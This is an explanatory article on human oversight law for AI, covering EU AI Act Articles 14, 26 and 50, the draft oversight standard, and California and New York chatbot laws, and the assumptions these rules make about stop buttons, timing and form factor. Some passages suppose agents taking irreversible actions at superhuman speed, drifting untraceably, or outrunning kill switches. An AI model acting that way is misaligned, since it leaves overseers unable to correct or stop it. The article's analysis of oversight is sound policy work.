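# Human oversight rules and the kinds of AI system they assume

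## What do oversight rules assume about AI systems?

Human oversight rules are laws that require a person to be able to review, understand, override or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. This duty is called an oversight mandate. The best-known is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Article 14 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

One such duty is that a person must be able to stop the system. This is easy for a chat product. The company that runs the service halts the program, and the worst result is usually an unfinished answer. A robot that balances on two legs, however, needs its motors running to stay upright. If someone cuts the power, it falls, perhaps onto that person. The duty is worded the same way in both cases, but it works for the chat product because that system does no harm once it is off, a condition the wording leaves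 out.

### Three families of duty

Human review duties require a person to examine an output or decision and have the power to change it. Interface and information duties require the maker to provide what that person needs, such as a display, instructions and warnings about the system's limits. Stop duties require a way to halt the system, popularly called a "kill switch". One provision can contain all three. For example, the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page includes human-machine interface tools, the ability to override an output, and a "stop" button or similar procedure.

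The activity behind these duties is much the same in each family. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. To monitor the system, overseers must get the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and an intervention that is available at that moment. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A law can appoint an overseer, but several of the other preconditions depend on how the system is built.

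### Models, systems and the parties behind them

An AI product has several parts, and often several owners. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, surveyed academic definitions and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between model and system unclear in many of them. They define the model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. They define the AI system as one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. By this definition, the system includes a chatbot's standing instructions from its operator and any database it searches for facts.

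The interface can be an application programming interface (API) instead of a screen. An API lets one program call another with no person present. For example, a bank's software can send an applicant's details to a model through an API, receive a score and pass it to the program that writes the letter to the applicant. A chain like this, in which each step's output automatically feeds the next, is called a pipeline.

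Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call the software around a model the "harness". The harness determines which tools the model can use, handles its credentials and memory, and may include approval gates and monitoring. Oversight features such as stop buttons, approval prompts and logs are part of the harness or the interface, not the trained parameters, so it is up to whoever assembles the system to provide them. That may be a different company from the one that trained the model.

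The AI Act divides duties among parties in a similar way. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash is not a deployer. A company that builds a model into a system is a downstream provider, whether the model is its own or another firm's.

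The line between a model and the application built on it can decide who is responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues cite the dispute over AlienChat, a Chinese chat application whose developers a court convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the output.

Form factor means the form in which AI is supplied and used. Recital 97 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists several ways to place a model on its own on the market: software libraries, APIs, direct download and physical copies. The systems that people build from models vary more widely. A chat product answers a user's questions. A decision-support screen shows a professional a score or a recommendation. A pipeline passes its output to other software. An agent pursues a goal over many steps by using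 tools and taking actions, and a robot or a driverless car turns outputs into movement. These systems also differ in where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a contracted cloud company controls, while anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The categories overlap, since an agent can run on an open-weight model inside a robot.

### Finding what a rule leaves out

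A form-factor assumption is a fact about the system that must be true for a rule to work but that the rule does not state as a condition. A reader can find these assumptions by listing every fact that must hold for someone to perform the duty, then removing those the rule states.

Suppose a law requires that "a trained employee must review each decision". For this to be possible, the system has to produce decisions that a reader can tell apart, the decisions have to reach the employee, and the employee has to be trained and have time to read them. The law states only the training requirement. The other three conditions are assumptions.

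Some rules state more of their assumptions. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors that safety systems should start automatically, without human intervention, for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. This makes the speed of the fault an explicit condition. Where operators do have to act, the plant's owner must show by analysis that they have enough time.

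Seven assumptions recur in rules about AI:

1. The system produces separate outputs. A reviewer needs a unit to review, such as an answer or a score. An agent may generate a stream of small actions instead, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that each can matter little while their cumulative effect is severe.
2. A person sees the outputs. Chat companies advise users to check answers and agents ask users for approval, so the user doubles as the overseer, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes. In a pipeline there may be no user.
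3. There is time before the outputs take effect.
4. One party is in control. If one firm trained the model, another wrote the harness and a third runs the servers, each may be able to switch off only its own part.
5. The connection lasts. A correction or a stop command has to reach the system, and it cannot reach a copy on a computer that is offline.
6. The effects are reversible. Once people have acted on a harmful output, or its effects have spread to other systems, stopping the source may prevent further damage and still leave the earlier damage in place, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). For agents that take irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore calls for confirmation before high-impact steps.
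7. The system is in a safe state when it stops, meaning a condition in which it causes no unacceptable harm.

Several of these assumptions can fail at once. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that kill switches and rollbacks will always work for agents, which may operate at superhuman speed and scale and take irreversible actions.

A law that relies on an unstated fact about AI systems is not necessarily defective. The European Commission's preliminary view is that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", and a broadly worded duty can lead a provider to make the assumed fact true of its product. For example, a payment agent has no natural pause before money leaves an account, but its provider can add one. This argument is good where the provider can make such a change without too great a burden, but the burden can be heavy. Baum and colleagues give the example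 of an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve every item, she would lose most of the benefit of delegating the work. Providers cannot supply some facts at all, such as a lasting connection to a model that strangers have downloaded. In those cases, a broad duty either goes unmet or amounts to a ban on that way of releasing a model, which legislators may or may not have intended.

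### The timing condition

The third assumption can be written as an inequality. Oversight can prevent a harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm,

where the time to harm runs from the system's error to the moment when nobody can any longer prevent its effect.

Suppose a bank's system wrongly refuses a loan at 4 p.m. and the bank posts the letter at 10 a.m. the next day, so the time to harm is 18 hours. A reviewer opens the file after two hours, spots the error at once, spends half an hour deciding what to do and takes five minutes to withdraw the letter. That takes 2 hours and 35 minutes in total, so the condition holds easily. With the same software, the condition fails if the reviewer opens the files only on Fridays.

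Suppose a trading program sends a mistaken order that executes in five milliseconds. A person takes about a fifth of a second just to react to a light, which is forty times as long, and needs more time to judge whether the order makes sense. Better training or a clearer screen cannot close that gap. A person can still set a limit on order size beforehand for a machine to enforce, or the firm can hold large orders until someone approves them, which gives people time to catch a mistake but slows those trades.

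Engineers who design protection for chemical plants and refineries use the same comparison, and they call the right-hand side process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not operate. This definition comes from IEC 61508, the international functional safety standard. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* adds that, under the related standard for the process industries, this time is a property of the process alone. More staff or faster reviewers therefore change only the left-hand side.

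That side also has a close counterpart in *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), which adds up the response times of the sensor, the logic that decides and the final element that acts, often a valve. The total must be shorter than the process safety time, less an allowance for a late trip. A common rule of thumb is to use less than half of the available time. Dearden leaves a margin because equipment slows as valves stick and sensors foul. The 50 per cent rule allows response time to grow by about 7 per cent a year, compounded over ten years. People who watch AI systems slow down too, although no such figure exists for them. Baum and colleagues note that attention drifts over long periods of monitoring and that anomalies come to look familiar. An arrangement that only just meets the condition at launch may therefore well fail it later.

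Under *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a safety function may consist of a sensor, an alarm, a human operator who responds and the equipment that carries out the response. This arrangement can go badly wrong, as it did at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, two operators there faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. The plant would have satisfied a rule that required only people and screens. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* now recommends alarm levels that leave operators enough time to respond before the plant's condition escalates.

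It also matters when the counting starts. ONR counts its 30 minutes from when operators learn that protective action is needed, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the event that began the fault. The difference may be small in a plant full of instruments, but an AI system's error often looks like any other output and sets off no alarm. Detecting it can take longer than all the other steps combined, and counting only from discovery would then leave out most of the delay.

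Oversight can still be useful after the deadline. The bank can reopen the loan file, and a developer who watches results over several weeks can retrain a model that has begun to drift, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. Such work corrects past errors or prevents future ones, but it does not meet a duty to catch an error before it takes effect.

### The screen and the factory machine

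Oversight rules also assume forms of AI system other than chat. Article 14 addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, particularly in systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions that people take. This describes decision-support software, where a professional reads a score, thinks about it and then decides. Outputs are separate, a person sees each one, and nothing happens until that person acts.

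The "stop" button and the halt "in a safe state" suit a factory machine, which stands in one place, has an operator within reach of the button, and is usually less dangerous at rest than in motion. The machine may have no outputs to read. Like the screen, the chat product has a reader for every answer, and because it is a hosted service, one company can switch it off. If its model is moved to a pipeline, there may no longer be a reader, and if the company releases the model for download, it can no longer switch it off.

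## What kind of system does Article 14 of the EU AI Act describe?

Article 14 best fits systems where a trained employee watches a screen or a machine and can intervene. Its wording can also cover other systems, but someone then has to decide what phrases such as "as appropriate and proportionate" mean for each product.

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one. A system is also high-risk if its intended use falls in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and the administration of justice. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, these areas include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Providers do not have to comply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

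### The clauses and their assumptions

The table follows the European Commission's official text. The third column lists the unstated facts that each provision depends on, and the fourth gives the wording that makes the provision more flexible.

| Provision | Requirement | Form-factor assumption | Wording that loosens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Human-machine interface tools | The overseer has somewhere to look and something to operate | The tools need only be "appropriate" |
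| 14(1) | Effective oversight "during the period in which they are in use" | A person is on hand while the system runs | No set frequency, and no approval of each output |
| 14(4)(a) | Ability to understand the system's capacities and limits and to monitor it for anomalies | Its behaviour is steady enough to learn, and its errors look unusual | Only "relevant" capacities and limits |
| 14(4)(b) | Awareness of automation bias | A person reads the output before deciding | "In particular" makes decision support the leading case, not the only one |
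| 14(4)(c) | Correct interpretation of the output | There is a separate output that a person can read | Allowance for the tools and methods "available" |
| 14(4)(d) | Power not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | The output waits for a person, or its effect is reversible | "Or" between the options |
| 14(4)(e) | Power to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state | Someone can reach the control in time, and the system has a safe halted state | "Or a similar procedure" |
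| 14(5) | Confirmation of a biometric identification by at least two people | Each match is separate and waits for both of them | Exemption in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the check disproportionate |

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities in Article 14(4), so a provider can argue that its product needs only a weak form of one of them. Article 14(3) gives providers further discretion. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the provider can build them in "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

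People can oversee a system in use without approving every output. For example, if a bank's software refuses loans, staff could check the refusal rate each day and reopen suspicious files. Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watch list. It bars the deployer from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 explicitly requires human confirmation before action, so the article probably does not demand it for every high-risk system. Recital 73, in the Council of the European Union's text of the Act, supports this reading because it describes the two-person check as an "enhanced" requirement. The same recital keeps the check fairly light. The two people may work for different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries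 can be enough to record what they did.

The options in Article 14(4)(d) suit different systems. A loan officer can disregard a recommendation simply by not following it, but if the software has already sent the refusal letter, the officer needs a way to reverse the refusal. The clause concerns what the overseer can decide "in any particular situation", which suggests that the overseer chooses among the options and that the provider should offer all of them unless one would be disproportionate. This wording weighs against a claim a provider might make, that the word "or" lets it offer only one.

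Article 14(4)(e) requires that halting the system leave it in a safe state, which a plain duty to fit an off switch would not. The clause assumes that such a state exists. A two-legged robot has one only if its maker provides it, for example with a routine that lowers the robot to the floor before the motors cut out. That routine could well count as a "similar procedure", and this loose wording lets the maker leave out a literal button while still serving the clause's purpose.

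### Built-in limits and trained staff

Recital 73 also describes oversight that doesn't require anyone to watch the system. Where appropriate, a high-risk system should have built-in operational constraints that it cannot override, and it should respond to its human operator. The preset limit on order size in the earlier trading example is one such constraint.

Recital 75 goes further and mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation when an anomaly occurs or it leaves predetermined boundaries. The legislators classed these automatic stops as technical robustness, which Article 15 governs, not human oversight. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties, and Article 14 contains no clause on built-in constraints. A provider of a very fast system can therefore cite recital 73 to support a design with hard limits, but cannot be sure that hard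 limits alone count as effective oversight "by natural persons".

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the system logs they control for at least six months. They can decide how to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the measures the provider has indicated.

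The power to suspend use works even when the user of a system cannot shut it down with a "stop" button. For example, a bank that rents a scoring service cannot shut down the provider's servers, but it can stop sending applications to them. This protects the bank's own applicants but not the customers of other banks that use the same service.

Article 26 assumes a deployer with employees. A chat product used at home has no deployer, and nobody has trained its user to oversee it or assigned them the task. Most chat products are not high-risk in any case, and the main rules that apply to them are the transparency rules in Article 50.

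A business can nevertheless bring a chat product under Article 14, for example by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. Under recital 84, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The employer would then have to supply the oversight tools for software that another firm designed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The original provider must now give such an employer documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chat company can do that in its terms of use, and the employer then has to build or buy the oversight functions without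 its help.

### A product-safety law proposed in 2021

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, according to its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. Recital 48 of the proposal already covered human oversight, and *EU AI Act human oversight* identifies it as the forerunner of recital 73. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts that legislators added the separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The main structure of the high-risk rules is therefore older than the products that now dominate public debate about AI.

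That structure comes from EU product-safety law. A manufacturer finishes a design, checks that it meets the legal requirements and sells it with instructions for use. Article 14 follows the same sequence. The provider identifies the oversight measures before the system goes on the market, and the deployer receives a system that its staff can oversee. Recital 79 makes one person or company, the provider, responsible for the system even if somebody else designed it.

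This arrangement suits a press or a medical device, which leaves the factory in its final form. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries when they enter use, fairly stable risks, and a clear division of roles among the parties. According to the paper, these assumptions work for many conventional AI systems but fail easily for agents. An agent given access to a new tool after it is sold may be able to do things that no measure in the original instructions covers.

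Article 14's wording brings to mind a factory machine and a decision-support screen. Both fit this tradition because each has a worker stationed at it. However, the article no longer applies directly to machinery, because the Digital Omnibus moved machines into their own sectoral law.

### Software without a screen

Under Recital 97, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface". The European Commission relies on this recital in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an online FAQ answer. The Commission reasons that an agent will "typically" be an AI system because it usually has some form of interface, which is a system component. It adds that it is difficult to be more precise while "agent" has no legal definition.

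This reasoning gives no clear answer for software that people never see. If every AI system needed a user interface, the lending pipeline described earlier would not count as an AI system, and the high-risk duties would not apply to it even though nobody looks at its decisions.

The binding definition in Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It does not mention a user or a screen, and recital 97 lists a user interface only as an example of a component. The lending pipeline is therefore very probably an AI system, and a high-risk one because it assesses creditworthiness.

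Whether an API counts as an interface depends on why one is asking. Recital 97 treats an API as one way to put a model on the market, so a developer that sells only API access is supplying a model, and the customer who connects it to other software creates the system. If a firm instead sells a finished credit-scoring service with its own configuration and data, the service is already a system, and the API is only how customers reach it.

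An API on its own is a poor candidate for a human-machine interface tool under Article 14(1), since it connects two machines. But a scoring service could accept API calls that hold a decision, replace a score or halt processing, and its provider could instruct the bank to build a console from which staff send them. Article 14(3)(b) appears to allow this, as it covers measures that the provider identifies and the deployer implements. In non-binding guidance, Spain's AI supervisory agency takes a stricter view and expects the provider to supply the interface and the deployer to use it (AESIA, 2025). It adds that such interfaces for AI are usually at an early stage of development. Neither recital 97 nor the Commission's answer on agents settles whether the provider must supply the interface itself.

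On the most plausible reading, then, the Act still covers a provider that leaves out the screen, and the provider must make sure that its customer gets a screen or some other way for a person to follow the system and intervene.

### A neutral definition and a less neutral duty

Good evidence suggests that the legislators meant the Act to be neutral about architecture. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the lack of a legal category for agents as deliberate, because the Act regulates systems, "not architectural patterns". Legislators don't have to rewrite a functional definition each time designs change, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12* gives flexibility for "rapid technological developments" as an aim. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give no exhaustive list of AI systems because the variety is too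 wide. The Commission's formal request for standards under the Act also describes such standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based".

Most of this evidence, however, concerns the definition of an AI system, and a law with a neutral definition can still impose a duty that suits some systems better than others. *Regulating AI Agents* finds the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that are meant to run largely without people. The article's core duty is to achieve a result, effective oversight, and everything more specific is subject to proportionality. But providers and inspectors will work mainly from the specific clauses, which name an interface, an output to interpret and a button. A provider with an unusual design therefore has to justify departing from clauses that the maker of a decision-support screen can simply follow.

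The two papers agree more on results than on principle. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements, so even a neutral rule can keep a design off the market. People who think nobody should sell a high-risk system that its users cannot oversee will see this as the rule working as intended. The objection is stronger when a system could be safe by other means, such as hard limits and automatic stops, and fails the requirements only because no person can follow it in real time.

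The July 2026 amendments show that EU legislators distinguish between forms of AI when they think it matters. One amendment bans, under certain conditions, AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. In explaining the safeguards, the European Parliament and Council refer to providers that keep effective control through a platform or web interface and could track and report misuse. They also allow corrective measures to depend on how a system reaches its users, including by open-source release. Another amendment gives emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", a code in the list that defines which kinds of system an assessment body is competent to assess. The legislators left the text of Article 14 unchanged, without adding a comparable distinction.

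### The draft standard and the Spanish guidance

A harmonised standard will determine much of what Article 14 means in practice. Once the EU publishes such a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC first combined human oversight with logging and transparency in a single draft. Their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) now covers only logging in its first part and human oversight in a separate third part, prEN 18229-3.

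The headings of that third part, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), suggest a wider range of systems than the article's vocabulary does. Two of them, on the "reaction timeframe" and the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", bear on the timing condition. The draft sorts measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has separate entries for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which supports the view that an overseer should have all three powers. The draft refers to a "safe state transition" rather than the Act's "stop" button, and that term fits the robot that lowers itself to the floor.

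If the final standard keeps this structure, the provider of a fast pipeline may gain a recognised way to comply without having a person at every step. Much would then depend on when it is enough to review decisions afterwards. Later review can work for a loan refusal, which the bank can reopen, but not for an irreversible action.

The standard was still a draft in autumn 2026. DIN published it on 7 August and set a 7 October deadline for comments. To speed up delayed AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote on a draft that gets a positive result at this stage and to leave the comments for the next edition. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that this shortcut covered six of the most delayed drafts. If it also applies to the new oversight part, the first edition could contain problems that commenters had already pointed out.

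Until the standard is final, providers can turn to guidance from Spain's AESIA. AESIA distinguishes human-in-the-loop systems, where a person validates every action before the AI takes it, from human-on-the-loop systems, where the AI acts and a person can reverse the action later. It acknowledges that there are often too many actions to validate each one, but it usually recommends doing so for high-risk uses because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse.

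AESIA avoids the difficulty in its two worked examples by limiting what the AI does. In one, an official validates each grant of social aid that the system proposes. In the other, a doctor validates each dose that a smart insulin pump proposes, and the patient then fills the pump with that amount. Both systems only make recommendations, so the pump is in effect decision-support software. A pump that set a new dose every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day for each patient, more than any clinic could provide.

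AESIA also calls for a way to deactivate any system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy. This is simpler than requiring a halt in a safe state, and the difference could matter for an insulin pump, since deactivation may interrupt treatment. AESIA also proposes a "forced error" mode, which works for many kinds of system. In this mode, used only in testing and training, the system makes deliberate mistakes, such as giving an inappropriate dose, so that the deployer can see whether its overseers notice. The draft standard likewise has a heading on testing for automation bias. Such tests measure whether people actually catch errors, rather than just whether they have a screen and a button.

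### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to begin applying on 2 August 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing late standards and guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. These could settle the status of an API or what "appropriate and proportionate" means for a pipeline.

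Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Parliament and Council explain this grace period in terms of manufactured goods. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a "type and model", it can go on selling identical units without new obligations. This is easy to apply to a scanner, but a hosted service that changes every few weeks has no units to count, so its provider will need to know which updates change the design significantly.

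## Which rules are written for chat products?

Companion chatbot laws in California and New York, along with Article 50 of the EU AI Act, impose duties that apply during a conversation. All of them require companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and the American laws also require reminders and help for users in crisis. Unlike Article 14, these rules do not require a trained overseer, and they leave users to decide how far to trust the machine and when to stop.

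### California's companion chatbots

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". It mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions as ways of meeting those needs, but it is not entirely clear whether a chatbot must have both. Before the bill became law, Crowell & Moring warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that plaintiffs might argue that either one is enough.

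The law excludes three kinds of product:

- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- video game characters that reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics;
- stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant, if they do not sustain a relationship and are unlikely to produce outputs that stir the user's emotions.

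The law firm ZwillGen observes that these exclusions protect a product only as long as it avoids emotional or sensitive subjects. This is clearest for games and speakers. The law does not cover a kitchen speaker that sets timers and plays music. If the maker updates the speaker's software so that it can remember the family and talk about a bad day at school, the law probably does cover it, even though the hardware is the same.

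The duties fall on the operator, the person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. If a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, the operator must give a clear notice that it is not. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must disclose that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

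An operator can automate all of this, using software to detect a worrying message and display a hotline number without any employee reading the conversation. SB 243 therefore mostly requires operators to provide information, and a person with the power to intervene becomes involved only if the user calls the hotline.

### New York's two laws

New York enacted its first AI companion law in May 2025. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) is narrower than California's because it depends on what the system is designed to do. A system counts as an AI companion only if it simulates a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law leaves out systems that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which probably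 excludes many general-purpose chatbots.

*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, protects adults as well as children. The operator must give every user a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The operator may give it "either verbally or in writing", so a companion without a screen can speak it. The law also requires a crisis protocol, and the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

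The second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), it covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface, "including via writing or sound", that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. A general-purpose chatbot clearly fits. Systems for customer service or technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, so marketing a chatbot as a productivity tool no longer helps a company avoid coverage.

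This law prohibits behaviour instead of requiring notices. It lists twelve "unsafe" features, such as claiming to be alive, flattering the user, and using personal information from an earlier session. Operators may offer these features only to people they have confirmed to be adults through an accepted age check. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that penalties can include shutting down the chatbot.

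### California's laws of September 2026

On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more chatbot laws. SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, replaces SB 243's duties towards minors with a much longer list. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day, turn off push notifications and, with some exceptions for older teenagers, turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. A notice repeated "periodically during extended interactions" replaces the fixed three-hour reminder, which a child on the default settings could never reach.

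*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But when the threat is credible and imminent, the law's text lets an operator either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

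SB 1119 assumes more about the product than SB 243 did. It relies on sessions the operator can time, accounts a parent can link, and an interface the operator can test with children. To learn a user's age, operators first use a California system in which an app requests an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. A telephone line has no operating system or app store to supply one. Its operator can still comply by using another permitted source of age information or by treating every caller as a child, though the second option may give adults a restricted service.

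Until 1 January 2031, the other law, *SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026), prohibits making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16.

### Article 50 and the Commission's guidance

Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. If a provider means its AI system to deal directly with people, it must build the system so that they find out, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that providers are exempt where this is already obvious.

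The article protects anyone who interacts with the system, even someone who isn't a "user", never signed up for it, and has no lasting relationship with it. It provides less protection than the American laws, however, because it has no crisis protocol or time limit.

In July, the European Commission (2026) prepared guidelines on Article 50, to be formally adopted once all the translations were ready. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* reports that the guidelines count chatbots, voice assistants, companion devices, humanoid robots and AI agents as interactive systems. The interaction can be auditory, visual or physical, but it must be direct. The guidelines exclude simple automation that is not AI, such as a program that sends rule-based quick answers. In a separate answer on agents, the Commission says that Article 50 applies to an agent if it is intended to interact with people or generate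 content.

Providers can also follow a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. According to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*, the guidelines complement this code. The code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, so the guidelines will be more useful to a provider deciding what a voice agent should say at the start of a call.

### Four cases

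| Case | Who has the duty | Who needs the notice | Where it could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toy that talks | The company that offers the toy and its chat service | The child, and the parent who buys the toy | In the toy's speech, on the box or in a phone app |
| A model supplied by API to another company's app | The app company | The app's user | In the chat window |
| A voice agent that telephones a third party | In the EU, the agent's provider; under the companion laws, often nobody | Whoever answers | In the first words of the call |
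| An agent that emails a stranger | In the EU, the agent's provider; under the companion laws, usually nobody | The recipient | At the top of the first email |

SB 243 already covers a teddy bear sold as a friend. The exclusion for speakers does not apply because the bear is meant to stir emotions. SB 867 bars new bears of this kind from the market, but it does not prohibit families from using one they already own. If the company keeps the chat service running, it remains an operator and will need time limits and parental controls from July 2027. Since the bear has no screen, the company could provide these through a phone app for parents.

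New York's two laws do not ban such toys, but the second prohibits a bear from telling a child that it is alive or has feelings, which rules out much of what a toy bear would normally say. Article 50 covers the bear as a companion device. In every jurisdiction the bear can speak the notice aloud, but a three-year-old may not understand what "artificial intelligence" means. According to the compliance company TrustArc, the EU guidelines call for special consideration for children. When the child is very young, probably only the parents can understand a notice, and only if it is addressed to them.

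**The model behind an app.** If a small company builds a companion app on a large developer's model through an API, the app company is the operator in California and New York because it makes the chatbot available to users. New York's first law separately defines an AI model as a "component", which supports the view that supplying a model is different from providing a companion. In the EU, the app company is the provider of the system, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. The rules cover this case and sensibly place the duty on the app company, which controls the interface, while the developer may not know who is using the chatbot or for how long.

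SB 1119 is harder for the app company to follow. The company must assess the risks to children before it releases a substantially modified chatbot, but the developer may change the model without the company's involvement. To comply, the company needs a contract that gives it advance notice of changes or lets it stay on a fixed version. The law also requires independent audits, but until 2032 it exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, even if a far larger company trained the model they use.

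When a voice agent phones a restaurant to book a table for someone, the employee who answers is not using a companion for "personal use", as New York's first law requires. The agent is probably not a companion chatbot under California's law either, because it is making a booking rather than building a relationship. Article 50 does cover the call, because the provider intended the agent to speak to people and a realistic voice does not make it obvious that the caller is a machine. The agent can comply by identifying itself as a machine in its first sentence. If the employee passes the phone to someone else, the agent should repeat the notice, because the new person may not have heard it.

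The second New York law is less clear. It covers systems that work by sound but defines a covered user circularly, as a user of such a system, so a 15-year-old who answers the restaurant's phone may or may not count. An operator could hardly check the age of everyone who answers, but it could keep the prohibited features out of all its calls, for example by never letting the agent claim to be human.

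An agent that handles a researcher's email may write to a colleague who doesn't know the agent exists. If the researcher reads each draft and sends it herself, the colleague is corresponding with her, and Article 50(1) probably does not apply. If the agent sends the email and answers the reply without her review, the interaction is direct, and the provider must design the agent to disclose that it is an AI. A line at the top of the first email would be enough. But the email comes from the researcher's own account, and she may tell the agent to remove the line. Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider, so much depends on whether the provider lets her remove it.

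Article 50(2) separately requires machine-readable marks on generated text. According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add them. Such a mark will not inform the colleague unless her email software checks for it.

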